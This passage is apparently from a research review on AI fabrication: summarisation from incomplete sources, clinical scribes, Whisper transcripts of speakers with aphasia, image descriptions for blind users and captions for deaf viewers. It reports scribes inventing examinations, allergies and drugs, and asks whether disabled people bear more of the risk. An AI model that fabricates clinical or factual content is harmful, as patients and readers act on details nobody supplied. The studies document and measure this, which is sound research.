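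Suppose a table gives a person's profession as "writer" but omits nationality, and the target ends "is a French writer". After "is a", the network with the table gives "writer" a high probability and "French" perhaps only 1%. The network without the table spreads its probability over many nationalities and jobs, and might give "French" 4%. The table has made "French" a quarter as likely, which is a support score of −2 bits, so the method flags the word. It does not flag "writer", which the table made more likely. If the full sentence has six words and only "French" is flagged, the sentence's score is one sixth.

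Filippova tested this on WikiBio, which pairs tables of facts with the opening sentences of Wikipedia biographies. An earlier study had found information that was not in the table in 62% of those sentences. Human raters judged 51% of the ordinary model's sentences faithful, and 66% of those from the model with tags. Both models covered an average of 4.5 facts from the table. A simpler label, the share of the target's words that do not appear in the table, raised the faithful share to 76% but lowered coverage to 4.3 facts. A model trained on only the cleanest fifth of the data left out more of the table.

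The method removes details that the source gives no evidence for, but keeps those that a well-informed reader might infer. For example, one target described a man as "a yugoslav footballer and manager" and got a score of zero, though his table gave neither nationality nor occupation. The names of his clubs and his years as a manager are good evidence of his occupation, and they may also have made "yugoslav" a reasonable guess.

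### Scrambled text inside a model

In a noisy source, unlike an incomplete one, the words are present but disordered. In *From Noise to Narrative*, Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025) studied what happens inside a network as its input becomes noisier. As Aparin and colleagues did for Whisper, they used sparse autoencoders to break the network's signals into separate features, which they call concepts. They cut texts into pieces of 30, 10, 6, 2 or 1 words, shuffled the pieces, and fed the result to Pythia-160m, a small language model.

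More concepts became active when the input was shuffled in smaller pieces. Shuffling single words raised the average number of active concepts by 81 at the ninth layer, where the effect was strongest. Shuffling small patches of photographs activated up to 38 extra concepts in CLIP's image network. When the researchers fed that network pure noise, they found features in its signals that matched recognisable kinds of photograph.

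They conclude that these networks impose meaning on input that has none. That may be right, but the autoencoders in the shuffling experiments were trained on ordinary text and pictures, so they may need more features to describe unfamiliar signals, whatever the network does with them. The finding also seems to conflict with the work of Kang, Setlur and colleagues, in which unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals, though a network could have more active features and weaker signals at once.

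In a separate experiment, Gemma 2B-IT, another small model, summarised 1,006 articles, and an automatic scorer rated each summary from 0 (faithful) to 1 (fabricated). The concepts active while the model read an article explained about 27% of the variation in these scores for articles held out of the analysis. In 73% of cases, they also correctly predicted whether a summary would score above or below the median; guessing would be right in 50%.

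Suresh and colleagues then switched off the ten concepts most closely tied to high scores. For the worst quarter of the summaries, the average score fell from 0.91 to 0.72. Some of this fall was to be expected because these summaries were selected for being bad.

The study suggests that the risk of fabrication can be partly predicted before the model starts writing. It does not show that noisier sources lead to more fabricated summaries, because none of the 1,006 articles was scrambled. The prediction could depend on an article's topic or length.

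### Requests for information that is not there

Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024), in *From Single to Multi*, tested missing information more directly. They gave five models two to ten news articles or conversations and asked for the main points on a related subtopic that none of the documents discussed. They instructed the models to answer "No insights found" if nothing was relevant. The share of correct refusals ranged from 21% for GPT-3.5 Turbo on conversations to 71% for Llama 3.1 70B on news.

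The models refused less often as the number of documents grew, so longer sources made this error more common. This counts against the idea that short sources are riskier, but not against the account of prior and evidence. No matter how many documents there were, they contained nothing on the subtopic, and a set of ten gave a model more material to mistake for an answer.

A model that should have refused may have reported something true on the wrong subject rather than invented anything. Belem and colleagues checked over 700 points by hand from summaries of subtopics that the documents covered. Most of the errors were off-topic, repetitive or too general, and at most 9% of any model's errors on news articles were fabrications. The paper's headline figure, that up to 75% of the content was hallucinated, therefore mostly reflects faults other than fabrication. The researchers did not classify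 the answers in this way when the subtopic was missing from the documents.

*FECT* (2025) gives a clear example of fabrication. The source was a call to a customer service centre that had reached only a voicemail message. When asked what the customer had called about, a language model answered "the management system". This is similar to transcribing silence as "thank you", but a single example can't show how common such answers are.

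### Gaps in clinical notes

Ambient scribes are programs that listen to a medical consultation and draft the doctor's note. The conversation often lacks the information needed to fill the note's standard sections. Cohen, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries*, compared draft notes from 3,000 US primary-care visits with the notes in the patients' records. They used a language model to classify why each missing fact was absent from the drafts. Of the missing facts, 32.0% were examination findings and measurements that nobody had said aloud, and 32.9% were found only in the patient's record. Transcription errors, which can also add invented text, accounted for 0.8%.

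Some scribes fill these gaps. For *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 staged or scripted consultations, none with real patients, through three commercial products and examined the 565 resulting notes. The AI model Claude Opus 5 searched the notes for errors, then both it and GPT-5.5 tried to refute each error it had rated as medium or high importance. Of the errors that survived, a physician on the research team reviewed 21 and upheld 20, and an independent clinician reviewed another 12 and upheld them all.

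Two of the products wrote up telephone consultations as though the doctor had examined the patient. In one, the doctor said that an examination would normally follow but was impossible by phone, yet the note included a physical examination section describing a rash. Usually the patient had described these findings, and the product fabricated only the doctor's observation of them. The error occurred in ten consultations, but Fox and colleagues could not calculate a rate because they had no reliable record of how many of the other consultations were remote.

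Inaudible passages had similar effects. When a patient's name was inaudible, one note had "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug, in its place. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was missing from the recording, and the note listed an allergy to aspirin. A doctor who trusted the note might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. Products connected to patient records would need to guess names less often, but the records wouldn't contain an answer that a patient first gave in the consultation.

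Staff in an outpatient trial reported the same kinds of fabrication. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* reports that 47% of those surveyed had seen hallucinations, including drug allergies, blood pressure readings and smoking status that nobody had discussed. Typical notes contain all of these. The prompt in *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions* (2026) instructs the model not to add other standard phrases, such as "follow-up in N weeks", unless the conversation supports them.

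### Is a short consultation riskier than a long one?

*One note in three* reports that 31.3% of the notes contained at least one confirmed error, but this figure includes omissions and depends heavily on the standard of proof. When Fox and colleagues reviewed a sample of the notes again, they found errors in 27.8% under the strict standard and 96.5% under a lenient one. They did not report whether notes contained more fabrication when less had been said.

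Comparing how often notes from short and long consultations contain hallucinations could mislead, because long consultations tend to produce long notes. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that Asgari and colleagues found hallucinations in 1.47% of 12,999 sentences from generated notes. If every sentence carried that risk independently, 14% of ten-sentence notes would contain a hallucination, compared with 45% of forty-sentence notes. Long consultations also tend to involve more complicated patients, which could raise the risk per sentence.

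A better test would remove one fact from a transcript, leave everything else unchanged, and check whether the model still fills it in. Cohen and colleagues altered transcripts in roughly this way, deleting parts of the conversation in some and replacing details with vague references in others, such as "same as last time" for a dose of metformin. However, they measured how many correct facts the notes contained, not how many false ones the model added. The evidence from clinical notes therefore shows that models fill gaps, but not how much the risk of fabrication rises as more information is missing.

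### Training on what clinicians wrote

Training on expert-written text can make fabrication worse. In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026) used Llama 3.1 8B to turn short accounts of hospital stays into instructions for patients going home. Clinicians counted the errors without knowing which method had produced each text.

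| Method | Unsupported facts | Contradicted facts |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 21 | 8 |
| Trained on clinicians' instructions | 50 | 7 |
| Revised with the help of a detector | 17 | 5 |
| Trained to prefer revised versions | 7 | 8 |

Training on the clinicians' instructions more than doubled the number of unsupported facts but left the number of contradictions almost unchanged. As with XSum, the likely reason is that the clinicians knew their patients and could consult the full record, whereas the model was given only the short account. The task and labelling rules come from *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (2024), which treats that account as the only source of truth about the patient, so a true detail from elsewhere in the record would count as unsupported.

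The last two methods use a detector that flags medical statements without support in the source. The model revises its draft in response, and the detector checks the revision. For the final method, the researchers paired each first draft with its revision and trained the model to make the revision more probable than the draft. Unsupported facts fell by two thirds but contradictions did not fall, which suggests that the training reduced guessing more than it improved reading. The counts are small, and the table shows the better of the two detectors for each method. The gain was also much smaller for Gemma 3 4B, whose total fell from 15 to 13.

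Consultation notes are also unreliable targets, though their most common fault is omission. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), an automated check of 98 human-written notes from two public collections found a material discrepancy with the transcript in every note. In the larger collection, 56% of the discrepancies were missing facts. Others stated a tentative judgement as certain, as when "i think you've got a little contusion" was recorded as a definite diagnosis.

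### Choosing words that the source supports

Decoding remedies do not change the model's training. The method of van der Poel and colleagues chooses words by probability as usual, but switches to the support score when the model is uncertain and spreads its probability over many words. This keeps the support score from affecting predictable words like "the", much as Favero and colleagues' confidence threshold does in image captions.

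Suppose a summary has reached "A man has died after a crash in", and the article mentions fog but no town.

| | Leeds | fog |
|---|---|---|
| Probability without the article | 4% | 0.1% |
| Probability with the article | 4% | 3% |
| Support score | 0 bits | +4.9 bits |

Choosing the most probable word gives "Leeds", which is made up, while choosing by support score gives "fog". The support score works here because the sentence can continue without naming a town. If the text so far were "Location of crash:", every plausible continuation would be a place, and the source would support none of them. A clinical note with a heading for allergies is much more like the crash heading.

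*Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023) presents context-aware decoding, which uses the same contrast as the image-captioning methods, with a document in place of the image. It improved the factuality scores of LLaMA, an open language model, by 14.3% on summarisation. Shi and colleagues found it particularly effective when the document contradicted what the model had learned in training. Such a document contains strong evidence to amplify. When the document has no relevant information, the contrast leaves only the model's prior, as it does for a black photograph.

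Comparing a model's predictions with and without the source can also overstate how much the source supports a word. Without an article, the word "cup" has a low probability, but any article about football makes it likely, even one about a league match. *Mitigating Hallucination in Abstractive Summarization with Domain-Conditional Mutual Information* (Chae, Choi and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares a word's probability given the article with its probability given only the article's general subject. "Cup" then gets a high score only if the article makes it more likely than football articles in general do. The method produced more faithful summaries on XSum.

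Another approach is to generate several summaries and keep the best. For each article, Maynez and colleagues used a classifier to pick which of four models' summaries was most likely to follow from the text. This raised the share of faithful summaries to 31.5%, from 26.9% for the best single model. The improvement was limited because for many articles none of the four summaries was faithful.

### Reporting the gap or asking about it

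A summary can avoid fabrication by leaving a subject out, but in medicine the omission can be ambiguous. If a note omits allergies, the patient may have none, nobody may have asked, or the recording may have missed the answer. If the note included "Allergies: answer inaudible", the next doctor would know to ask again. The preference training by Seethakantha and colleagues rewards removing unsupported statements, which does not teach a model to write such a line.

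Automatic checks are also much better at detecting additions than omissions. In their second paper, Fox and colleagues gave language models pairs of notes that were identical except for one error. The models scored the faulty note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered fact, but in only 50% to 63% when it was a missing one. Detection improved when a model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each in the note. This method can't reveal a question the doctor never asked, because the answer isn't in the transcript. The checker would also need a list of what every note should cover.

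Cohen and colleagues' system asks the clinician for missing information. It drafts a note, asks a question of up to 20 words, and updates the note with an answer of up to five words. In their tests, a language model with access to the correct note stood in for the clinician. Five rounds raised the share of correct facts from 46.9% to 48.8% on the real visits, and from 67.7% to 74.0% on one set of transcripts with details replaced by vague references.

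About 9% of questions made the results worse across notes and a related task of assigning diagnosis codes. In 40% of these cases, the answer contained nothing new, but the system rewrote its text anyway. In another 32%, the answer introduced a detail that the source did not support, such as which side of the body was affected.

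## Do disabled and marginalised people bear more of the risk?

How much harm invented text does to someone depends on more than how often a model invents it. A rough account multiplies four quantities:

$$\text{expected harm} = \underbrace{n}_{\text{uses}} \times \underbrace{r}_{\text{fabrications per use}} \times \underbrace{(1-d)}_{\text{chance of missing one}} \times \underbrace{c}_{\text{cost of a missed one}}$$

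In the 2024 study by Koenecke and colleagues, Whisper fabricated text in about 17 of every 1,000 segments from speakers with aphasia and 12 of every 1,000 from controls. Suppose someone with aphasia dictates 5,000 segments a year because typing is difficult, while someone without it dictates 1,000. The person with aphasia gets 85 fabrications and the other person gets 12. If Whisper fabricated at the control rate for both, the numbers would be 60 and 12, so about two thirds of the difference comes from how much each person uses the tool. Now suppose the person with aphasia notices 20% of the fabrications and the other person notices 80%. The first person then misses 68 fabrications a year and the second misses 2.4.

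The fivefold use and the rates of noticing are invented for illustration. We might expect heavy use because, as Mei and colleagues note, aphasia often impairs writing and typing too, leaving people with fewer alternatives when speech recognition fails. Most of the seven people with aphasia they surveyed used speech recognition often, but the survey had no comparison group. Heavy use also brings more benefit. The 85 fabrications come with 4,915 segments that contain none, so a high total of fabrications isn't in itself a reason to give up the tool.

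The same error can also harm some people more than others. *A Cross-Community Agenda for Speech AI* (Teleki, Wenzel and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which voice assistants' errors had different psychological effects on Black and white users, and another in which transcription errors lowered people's opinion of the speaker. Both studies concern recognition errors in general rather than fabrication in particular.

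### Supplying the input and reading the output

Speakers with aphasia and deaf people who read captions are at risk for different reasons. Someone with aphasia has atypical speech, which may raise the rate of fabrication, but they can compare the transcript with what they meant to say, unless aphasia has also affected their reading. For a deaf viewer, the rate depends on the speaker and the background noise, but the viewer can't check the captions against the sound. A blind person photographing a medicine box has both problems, because the photo is more likely to be blurred or badly framed and they can't check the description against it.

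In a medical consultation, the patient supplies much of the speech and the clinician reads the resulting note, but the patient suffers if the note is wrong.

Remedies for one group therefore don't carry over to another. Training a speech recogniser on aphasic speech would do little for a deaf viewer whose captions show invented words when music plays.

### What blind users can notice

Blind people already check descriptions by retaking the photo, trying another app, using their other senses or asking a sighted person. They also use context. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, mention blind users who recognised "accordion" as an error because the scene was a kitchen. But context is a weak check against fabrication, because a model's prior tends to add things that belong in the scene, such as a kettle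 in a kitchen, and these would raise no suspicion.

The three researchers tested whether disagreement between descriptions could warn people about unreliable claims. Fifteen blind people, six with some light perception, each reviewed descriptions of nine images and had up to four minutes per image to point out such claims. For three images they got a single description. For another three they got a list of nine, three each from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For the remaining three, a language model had merged the nine descriptions into one text, with phrases such as "marble or glass or wood", and a summary of where the models agreed and disagreed. Each column of the table covers 45 trials.

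| | One description | List of nine | Merged text and summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged per image | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| False claims correctly flagged | 7 | 42 | 63 |
| Speculative claims correctly flagged | 11 | 27 | 28 |
| Claims flagged by mistake | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Perceived reliability, out of 7 | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

The paper's headline figure, a 4.9-fold increase in flagged claims, includes false alarms and matters of opinion. Participants correctly flagged nine times as many false claims. False alarms also rose, but by less than correct flags. One participant doubted a correct mention of Romania on a map because only some of the models had included it.

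These results probably overstate how much better people became at detecting errors. Nine descriptions contain more false claims than one, so participants had more to find, and the counts don't show what share they caught. The researchers also chose difficult images, for which lower trust was appropriate. We don't yet know whether people would still trust descriptions of a clear photo that every model gets right.

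When people had only one description, they judged it by its style. Over half of the flags were for missing detail, and a few were for tentative wording. One participant judged the description of a bar chart very reliable because it didn't contain the word "perhaps", though that description was among those with the most factual errors.

Disagreement between models is also a useful warning only if their fabrications differ. In the product test by Garg and colleagues, three of the four models identified a box of Sprite Zero as Pepsi, so a summary of their captions would have shown a majority for Pepsi.

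The method also takes effort. A screen reader reads text aloud in order, so comparing nine descriptions means remembering all of them, and 13 of the 15 participants found the list too much to process. Eleven ranked the summary first, while three felt overwhelmed by the detail of the merged text. When participants could try their own images, most chose subjects where a mistake would matter, such as health care or the path of a tornado. That seems sensible, since few people would want to spend four minutes on an everyday item.

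### Captions without the sound

Whisper also produces closed captions, and a deaf viewer may have nothing to check them against. Christian Vogler, who is deaf and directs the Technology Access Program at Gallaudet University, told the Associated Press in 2024 that deaf and hard-of-hearing people cannot identify fabrications "hidden amongst all this other text". *OpenAI’s transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say* (Burke and Schellmann, 2024), the report that quotes him, also cites developers who found hallucinations in half or nearly all of their Whisper transcripts. Those figures are far above the 1.4% of segments in the aphasia study, but the developers were describing their own experience and did not use a common definition of hallucination or measure the same unit of text.

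Vogler and others at Gallaudet have since studied automatic captions on a larger scale. In *Are Caption Metrics Broken?* (Thompson, Waller and colleagues, 2026), 216 regular caption users, most of them deaf or hard of hearing, rated clips from live American television. Some clips had the original broadcast captions, most of which were probably produced by people, and others had automatic captions from the company AppTek.

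| | Broadcast captions | Automatic captions |
|---|---|---|
| Word error rate | 33.8% | 17.2% |
| Quality rating out of 7, in time with the sound | 5.09 | 5.20 |
| Quality rating out of 7, with typical delays | 3.66 | 4.81 |

Automatic captions had half the word error rate of broadcast captions, yet viewers rated the two about equally when both were in time with the sound. Three measures of caption quality, including word error rate, correlated fairly well with viewers' ratings of broadcast captions but much less well with their ratings of automatic ones.

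Undetected errors could explain part of this. Missing text was among the most common faults in the broadcast captions, and viewers may notice a gap in a conversation more easily than a wrong word that reads fluently. Only 57% of the participants used audio with captions at all, and 28% always had it on, so many may have been unable to check the captions against the speech. The study doesn't test this explanation, though, and another is possible. Error rates varied less among the automatic captions, which by itself tends to weaken a correlation.

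This study's measures don't separate fabrications from other errors, so they can't show how often the problem Vogler described occurs in 2026. Viewers' ratings couldn't reveal it either, because they reported how much of each clip they had understood, and someone who believes an invented sentence will report understanding it.

Captions could mark words to which the speech recogniser assigns low confidence. *How Users Experience Closed Captions on Live Television* (2024) cites research in which hard-of-hearing participants were more receptive to such features than deaf participants, some of whom reacted negatively. Marking would also miss many fabrications, because Whisper often assigns them high confidence.

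### Invented text in medical notes

Burke and Schellmann also reported that over 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a tool that the company Nabla built on Whisper, despite OpenAI's warning against using Whisper in "high-risk domains". Nabla estimated that the tool had transcribed seven million visits. Nabla said it knew about the fabrications and was working to reduce them, and that clinicians had to edit and approve each note. But the tool erased the recording, for what Nabla called "data safety reasons", so nobody could check a doubtful sentence against what the patient had said. Nabla may have changed its recogniser or this policy since 2024.

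The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examines how the Canadian province approved 20 AI scribes for its health providers. Each vendor had produced notes from the same two simulated consultations. Nine of the 20 systems fabricated information, such as a referral for therapy or the statement "no masses found". Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed, and 17 missed important details about the patient's mental health in at least one test.

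Nine failures in 20 pairs of notes would mean a fabrication in about one note in four, if the systems were equally reliable and their errors independent. The true rate could be higher because vendors generated the notes without supervision. They attested that the notes were unedited, but they could have run a recording several times and submitted the best result.

The accuracy of the notes counted for 4% of a vendor's score and controls against bias for 2%, while a presence in Ontario counted for 30%. Vendors didn't need a minimum score for accuracy or bias. They had to describe how they dealt with bias but didn't have to supply test results, so the approval process couldn't show whether patients with particular accents or speech disorders would get worse notes.

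The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian policy research organisation, considers the inaccuracies a manageable risk as long as buyers are disciplined and people review the notes. Some evidence supports a moderate view. Physicians quoted in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) reported invented diagnoses, examinations and medications, but also said that a scribe spared them the mistakes they made when typing and listening at once. A fair assessment would compare scribes' notes with those clinicians would otherwise write. How well review works depends on the error. A clinician should recognise the wrong drug soon after a consultation, but could easily miss an invented "no masses found" because it looks routine. The same physicians reported that scribes misgendered patients, an error that probably harms transgender patients more than others.

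### How strong is the case for disproportion?

Koenecke, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Perspective*, say that AI medical scribes put speakers with speech disorders and psychiatric illnesses at disproportionate risk. *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026) adds people with non-native accents, but bases this on earlier work by Koenecke and others, not on its own measurements. Teleki and colleagues cite evidence that fabrication is more frequent for people who stutter and people with aphasia.

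Several sources in this list share authors, so it contains fewer independent measurements than it appears to. Koenecke co-wrote both aphasia audits, the *Perspective* paper and the agenda by Teleki and colleagues. Schellmann co-wrote both audits and the Associated Press report. This overlap doesn't make the claim wrong, but agreement among these sources is weaker evidence than several separate teams finding the same gap in different data.

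There are also good reasons to doubt that disabled and marginalised people bear more of the risk in general. The gap in the 2024 aphasia study was only half a percentage point, and the researchers found no comparable fabrications from other companies' speech recognisers, though they searched those less thoroughly. Most studies of summaries and scanned documents have not compared groups of people. When Ginjala and colleagues masked 30% of the audio, the ratio between ethnic groups' error rates shrank in every model, though accuracy also fell sharply.

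The evidence of unequal treatment is much stronger for ordinary errors than for fabrications. The audit by Mei and colleagues examined both, with one regression on word error rate across all six services and another on Whisper's fabrications. With other factors held constant, aphasia added 6.6 percentage points to the word error rate, and African American speakers had a rate 4.9 points higher than white speakers, both clearly significant differences. The estimated odds of fabrication were about a third higher for African American speakers, but the data are also compatible with no difference.

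At least one result in the fabrication regression should make readers cautious. Speakers with a postgraduate degree had about 2.5 times the odds of a fabrication compared with speakers who had not been to college, and the difference is reported as highly significant. It's hard to think of a reason for this, and the regression was based on only 56 fabrications.

Ordinary errors can harm a patient as much as fabrications can, and an AI scribe can add to the harm by accurately recording someone else's mistake. In simulated consultations in English and Spanish, Rabotin (2026) found that AI scribes carried interpreters' mistakes into the clinical notes. A patient who needs an interpreter may be unable to read the note and correct it.

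### What affected communities ask for

Teleki and colleagues want developers to report a hallucination rate and a harmful hallucination rate as well as word error rate. They also want every aggregate score to come with an evaluation in which affected communities decide what counts as success. The team includes researchers from organisations that work with people who stutter or use communication devices.

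Communities differ on what counts as a correct transcript. People who stutter have asked for control over whether a transcript keeps their repetitions and blocks, and some researchers object that removing them erases part of a speaker's identity. The people with aphasia who spoke to Mei and colleagues preferred the cleanest version. A single standard would therefore fail one group or the other, and a setting that users can change seems the obvious answer.

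Many speech collections leave out the blocks, repetitions and drawn-out sounds that are common in stuttering, so Teleki and colleagues ask for new data and new ways of labelling it. They also point to projects in which communities build their own systems, such as Te Hiku Media's speech recognition for Māori and the Masakhane network's work on African languages. For medical scribes, the *Perspective* paper recommends ongoing audits, like those done on medical devices after they go on sale, with speech from a realistic range of patients and clinicians, several measures of error, and research into what both groups need.

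Fabrication will be difficult to measure for small groups. An auditor would need about 9,000 independent segments from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 17 and 12 fabrications per 1,000 segments, at the usual 5% significance level. Mei and colleagues had only 97 recordings from speakers with global aphasia, the most severe type in their data. For groups this small, altering the same recordings, as they also did, is probably more informative.

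### Rules that apply to these errors

Most rules directly relevant to these errors set service standards and don't address discrimination. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission requires television captions to be accurate and timely. According to Thompson and colleagues, regulators in countries including Britain and Canada have adopted a caption measure called NER. Trained evaluators compare the captions with the original video and grade each error by severity. People who can hear the programme can catch an invented sentence that a deaf viewer would miss.

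In April 2025, NHS England told health organisations to use only medical scribes registered as Class I medical devices. Ontario comes closer to a rule against discrimination, because its AI directive requires government systems to be "human rights–affirming and non-discriminatory". The Auditor General of Ontario drew on that directive to recommend that the province's purchasing agency require evidence of bias testing, or do the testing itself, before selecting an AI system. The recommendation concerned missing tests rather than harm to a particular patient, and it is not a legal ruling.

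Discrimination law may also fit these errors poorly. Mei and colleagues cite the four-fifths rule as an example of regulation based only on broad categories, though they do not suggest that anyone has enforced it against a speech recogniser. The rule, a guideline from American employment law, treats a hiring procedure as suspect if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's. If an employer rejected every applicant whose one-segment transcript contained a fabrication, then at the 2024 rates 98.3% of applicants with aphasia and 98.8% of the others would pass. The ratio is 99.5%, so the procedure would easily satisfy the rule, even though applicants with aphasia would be about 40% more likely to be rejected because of a fabrication.
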